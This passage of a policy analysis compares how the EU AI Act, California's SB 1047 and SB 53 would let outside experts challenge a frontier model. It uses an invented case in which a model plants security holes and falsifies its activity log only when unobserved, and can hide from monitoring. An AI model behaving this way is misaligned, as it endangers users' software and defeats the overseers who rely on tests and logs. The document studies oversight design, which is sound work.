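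Who chooses the verifiers can affect their independence. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them. The report suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers. This would weaken that pressure, though verifiers might then worry about pleasing the officials who assign them.

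None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly from January on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, wanted Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects the verifiers and who pays them.

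## One disputed model under the three designs

Suppose a developer releases a model in the EU and California on 1 February 2027. Companies use it to write software with little supervision. The developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $200 million. The EU AI Act and SB 53 would both cover the model, and so would SB 1047 if it had become law with its original thresholds. The model passed all the developer's safety tests.

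Twenty-five outside experts have tested the public version by 1 March. They report that it sometimes plants security holes in the software it writes and falsifies its activity log, but only when nothing in its surroundings suggests that anyone is checking. The developer replies that the experts' artificial set-up provoked this behaviour, and that its own monitoring has found nothing similar among customers. The experts answer that monitoring would also find nothing if the model were able to hide from it. Nobody has been harmed so far.

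Tests that find no problems are weak evidence about a model that may behave differently when it is being observed, but a contrived experiment may also reveal little about ordinary use.

### The EU timetable

All 25 experts sit on the EU's 60-member scientific panel. They can authorise a request for the developer's test records, provided someone has appointed a rapporteur to submit it, but they are six short of the majority needed for a qualified alert. Suppose they make the request on 1 March and the AI Office refuses it on 15 March, on the grounds that people who already suspect a danger can send an alert without the records. The Office has to give them that reason, but they still need six more votes to send an alert.

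In April, a university group repeats the experiment on ordinary company software and gets the same result. This persuades six more members, and the panel adopts an alert with 31 votes.

| Date in 2027 | Event | What determines the date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May | The panel sends the alert | The panel's vote |
| 13 May | The AI Office asks how often the behaviour appeared with standard logging switched on | The AI Office, which may ask at any time before it decides |
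| 27 May | The panel answers, which completes the alert | How fast the members work |
| 10 June | The AI Office must decide | Two weeks from the complete alert |

Without the question, the deadline would have been 17 May.

If the AI Office closes the alert on 10 June, 38 days after the panel sent it, the model stays on sale. The Office does not have to explain its decision, and the developer may never learn about the alert. The panel can send another one if 31 members still agree. No court hears the matter, because the panel can't sue and the developer has no reason to.

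If the AI Office decides to act, it must inform the AI Board, and three panel members will advise on the measures. The law fixes few dates after that, so the dates below are guesses. The Commission sends the developer a request for information on 24 June and receives a reply on 22 July. The reply doesn't settle the question, so the AI Office consults the Board and evaluates the model between September and December. On 10 January 2028, the Commission tells the developer that it intends to request an end to unsupervised use of the model, and gives it 10 working days to comment. The Commission could then make the request on 24 January, almost nine months after the alert.

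The developer could go to court much sooner. If it thought the request for information was unlawful, it could challenge the request until 3 September 2027, which allows the usual two months plus the 10 days added by the General Court's rules. Its objections could therefore reach the judges before the Commission had finished testing the model.

The Commission could try to move faster. It can request a withdrawal without an evaluation, but it would struggle to show that this was proportionate when the panel had only just reached a majority. It could order interim measures only on an initial finding that the developer had broken the Act, which would be harder to reach because this developer did test its model. The Commission's best argument would be that tests unable to detect concealment were not a proper assessment of the risk.

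### The same experts in California

If SB 1047 had become law, the 25 experts would have had no panel to work through. Even if one of them had held the AI safety seat on the Board of Frontier Models, the Board could only have approved tougher audit rules, which would have affected this model at its next yearly audit. The experts could have written to the Attorney General, who could have sued the developer but would not have had to reply to them.

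The experts might have done better to write to the developer first. Under the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, a safety incident occurred if a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, or if important controls failed, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. No injury was required, and there was no exception for behaviour during tests. The developer had 72 hours to report an incident, starting no later than when it learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. If the experts had sent their results on 3 May, the developer would have had to report by 6 May or be ready to argue that the results did not support such a belief.

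SB 1047 would also have protected some of the experts as whistleblowers, because its definition of employees included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. If one of the 25 had advised the developer for free and seen worrying internal results, the developer could not have used a confidentiality agreement to stop that person from telling the Attorney General. The Attorney General could then have published the complaint, with confidential parts removed, if he thought this served the public interest.

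The case would have reached a court only when the Attorney General sued, and the bill set no date for that. He could have asked immediately for a preliminary injunction to restrict the model while the case continued. In deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the judge would have considered how rigorously it had investigated the risks. Whether its tests could catch a model that behaves well only when watched would therefore have been relevant, and the 25 experts could have given evidence on this.

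Under SB 53, the experts can send a report to Cal OES, which doesn't have to read it. The report would probably not describe a critical safety incident, because the law's definition doesn't cover deception found in tests designed to elicit it or through monitoring other than the developer's. The experts designed their tests to elicit deception and used their own monitoring. The university's version of the tests is more realistic but has the same legal problem.

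The developer's transparency report must give people a way to contact the company, though the company does not have to answer. But if 25 experts wrote to the developer with evidence that the model could evade monitoring, and it kept telling customers that the model could not, it would later have more difficulty claiming good faith.

The Attorney General could sue over such a misleading statement, or over a broken promise in the developer's safety framework, but SB 53 provides only for a penalty. To restrict the model, he would have to use another law, as he is trying to do in his case against OpenAI.

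| | EU AI Act | SB 1047, if enacted | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may raise the concern | 31 of 60 panel members, through an alert | Anyone, by writing to the Attorney General | Anyone, by reporting an incident to Cal OES |
| Who must answer | The AI Office must decide but need not explain | Nobody | Nobody |
| Deadline for an answer | Two weeks, restarting after each question | None | None |
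| Who can restrict the model | The Commission | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the Attorney General sues under another law |
| When a court first hears the matter | When the developer challenges a Commission decision | When the Attorney General sues | When the Attorney General sues |
| Who reviews the outcome | The General Court, then the Court of Justice on points of law | State appeal courts | State appeal courts |

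Only the EU design lets the experts give an official a deadline. But California could well be faster if the Attorney General agreed with the experts. Under SB 1047, he could have gone to court the day after reading their letter, whereas the Commission would probably spend months gathering evidence first.

### Whether the experts should decide

In all three designs, the experts need an official to agree with them before anything happens to the model. One argument for giving the experts a binding vote is that they know more than the officials. Whether a clean test record means anything for a model that may recognise tests is a technical question that few officials or judges could answer without help. The developer employs people who could answer it, but it loses money if the answer is no.

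The experts also face less political and commercial pressure than officials do. Officials at the AI Office may worry about a trade dispute with Washington, and California's Attorney General has to win elections in a state where many AI companies are based. Panel members still have something at stake, because the Commission decides whether to reappoint them and some may hope to work for a developer one day.

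Expertise is less decisive when experts disagree. In the invented case, 29 of the 60 members did not vote for the alert. Some probably work in other fields, but others may have read the results carefully and found the set-up unconvincing. Even if all 60 agreed about the model's behaviour, they would still have to weigh the danger against the cost to every company that relied on the model, and scientists have no special authority on that question.

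Experts also make mistakes, and the low standard of proof for an alert makes false alarms likely. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models hide dangerous behaviour, and that the panel would suspect 90% of those and 10% of the sound ones. It would then suspect 14 models on average, of which 9.5 would be sound. These numbers are made up, but most suspicions will be wrong whenever dangerous models are rare enough compared with the panel's rate of false alarms.

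Alerts that are wrong two times in three are acceptable grounds for starting an investigation but not for ordering a recall. If the AI Office evaluated the 14 models with the same error rates as the panel, and its errors were independent of the panel's, about four-fifths of the models that failed both checks would be dangerous. This is a good reason to separate the alert from the decision to restrict a model, whoever makes that decision.

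Accountability is a further problem. The European Parliament can question the Commission and force all the commissioners to resign, but it can't remove a panel member for a bad decision. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) quotes an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, weighing the benefits of agencies' independence against the danger that they could become "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power". Independence would help panel members resist a developer, but it would also make it hard for anyone to correct them.

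A binding vote would also give developers more reason to influence the panel. If the model in the example earned $2 billion a year, each day off the market would cost its developer about $5.5 million, and one member changing sides would be enough to prevent that loss. The developer might fund members' laboratories or search their declarations of interest for grounds to exclude opponents. It can already lobby the Commission, and might find a few senior officials easier to influence than dozens of academics in different countries. But most panel members, unlike officials, have outside employers that a developer could fund.

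### What EU law allows experts to decide

EU case law limited the powers over models that legislators could give the panel. In *Meroni* (1958), the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had delegated powers under a scrap metal scheme to bodies set up under Belgian private law. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if others can review their use, but not a wide discretion to make policy, because this would move responsibility to people whom the treaties had not chosen. In *Romano* (1981), the Court added that the Council could not let an administrative commission adopt acts with the force of law.

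A later dispute about financial markets tested how strict these limits were. After the financial crisis, an EU regulation gave the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, emergency power to restrict short selling, which usually means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The United Kingdom argued that this power gave ESMA too much discretion.

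The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the challenge in January 2014. Its press release, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), explains that conditions and criteria limited ESMA's discretion. According to Stanley's *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, ESMA could act only if national authorities had failed to deal with a threat to the orderly working of financial markets or the stability of the financial system. ESMA also had to consult other bodies, and its measures lapsed after three months unless it renewed them.

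The Court's central finding was that these powers were "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review", and so satisfied *Meroni* (quoted in Repasi, *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, 2014). The Court found no "very large measure of discretion" of the kind the treaties forbid, according to the law report *United Kingdom v European Parliament and another (Case C-270/12)* (WLR Daily, 2014).

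Stanley read the judgment as clear support for a broad view of the EU's powers, while Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014) stressed that the Court could approve the power only by pointing out how narrow it was. Two of the chambers' barristers had represented the United Kingdom, which lost the case, so they had some reason to look for limits in the judgment. Still, the chambers' reading is the safer one to apply to the scientific panel.

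A power to withdraw any model that "poses concrete identifiable risk", the current wording for alerts, would probably fail the test. The phrase does not specify how serious the risk must be or how to weigh it against the model's benefits, so the panel would be making policy. A narrower power would have a better chance. For example, the panel might be allowed to suspend unsupervised use of a model for 30 days if two independent laboratories had shown, with a published method, that it falsified its logs. In the invented case, the university's result might have met that condition.

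The panel also differs from ESMA because it is a group of part-time advisers with no legal personality or staff of its own. The Commission could not fix this through its regulation on the panel, because Article 88 of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules on models. The legislators would have to amend the Act, and they might prefer to give the power to a new agency. Article 112 gives them an occasion to amend it, because the Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether the AI Office needs more powers, and by 2 August 2029 on whether a Union agency is needed to fix any shortcomings in enforcement.

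California has fewer legal obstacles. Its courts let the legislature give binding powers to an appointed board if the legislature settles the basic policy and provides enough guidance. The state's Air Resources Board, which has seats for people with particular expertise, already sets limits on vehicle emissions. California could create a similar board for AI models.

### Giving experts more influence without a binding vote

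If 20 members could send a minority alert, the 25 experts could have sent one on 1 March instead of waiting nine weeks for six more votes. With the same 38 days for handling, the AI Office would have had to decide by 8 April. It would probably receive more false alarms, but a false alarm means only some reading for an official and perhaps some paperwork for the developer. The alert should state how many members supported it and let the others attach their objections, so that nobody mistakes it for the panel's view.

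This change would be fairly easy because the Commission set the majority rule in its own regulation and could probably lower the threshold there. *Meroni* would not prevent it, because the alert would still not be binding.

A duty to give public reasons would matter most if the AI Office closed the alert. If it wrote on 10 June that the behaviour disappeared when companies used standard logging, the experts could test that claim and either drop the matter or send a better alert. If it wrote instead that it had no staff available, the public would learn that it had not rejected the science.

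The EU has already accepted a similar duty for AI systems. If the AI Office refuses a national authority's request, it must explain why within four months. Under the Council of the EU's text of the Digital Omnibus, it must also take "utmost account" of the request and, if it acts, keep the authority informed of major developments. Legislators could extend these duties to panel alerts, preferably with a shorter deadline. This would not take the disputed model off the market or give the panel a right to sue. California could similarly require Cal OES to reply to warnings from qualified experts, including warnings about dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

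Of these changes, only a temporary restriction pending review would protect anyone while the dispute continued, but it would also do the most damage if the experts were wrong. At $2 billion a year, 30 days off the market would cost the developer about $164 million, not counting losses to companies that depended on the model. Restricting only unsupervised use would cost less and would address the behaviour the experts found.

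If a 30-day restriction had started with the alert on 3 May, it would have ended on 2 June, eight days before the AI Office had to decide whether to act. The AI Office would need a firm deadline that it could not extend by asking questions.

Both the Act and the Commission's regulations already contain parts of such a procedure. The Commission has been able to order interim measures against models since 10 August 2026, when its regulation on evaluations and fines entered into force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But it can do so only if there appears to be a breach. For AI systems, by contrast, Article 82 requires a national authority that finds a high-risk system dangerous to make the company fix it, even if the company has followed every rule. When a company fails to correct a system that breaks the rules, Article 79 requires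 the authority to restrict the system provisionally. Other authorities and the Commission normally have three months to object, and if anyone does, the Commission decides the matter.

Something similar could work for models. A majority of the panel could ask for a restriction, and the Commission could have five working days to impose it or publish its reasons for refusing. The restriction would lapse after 30 days unless an evaluation supported it. Because the Commission would make the decision, *Meroni* would be much less of a problem, and the developer could challenge the restriction in court like any other order.

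In the invented case, the panel would send its request on 3 May, and the Commission would have to answer by 10 May. The Commission might reasonably refuse, because the vote was narrow and no harm had occurred. Refusing would be harder if 45 members had voted for the request, or if a customer had found one of the security holes in its own software.
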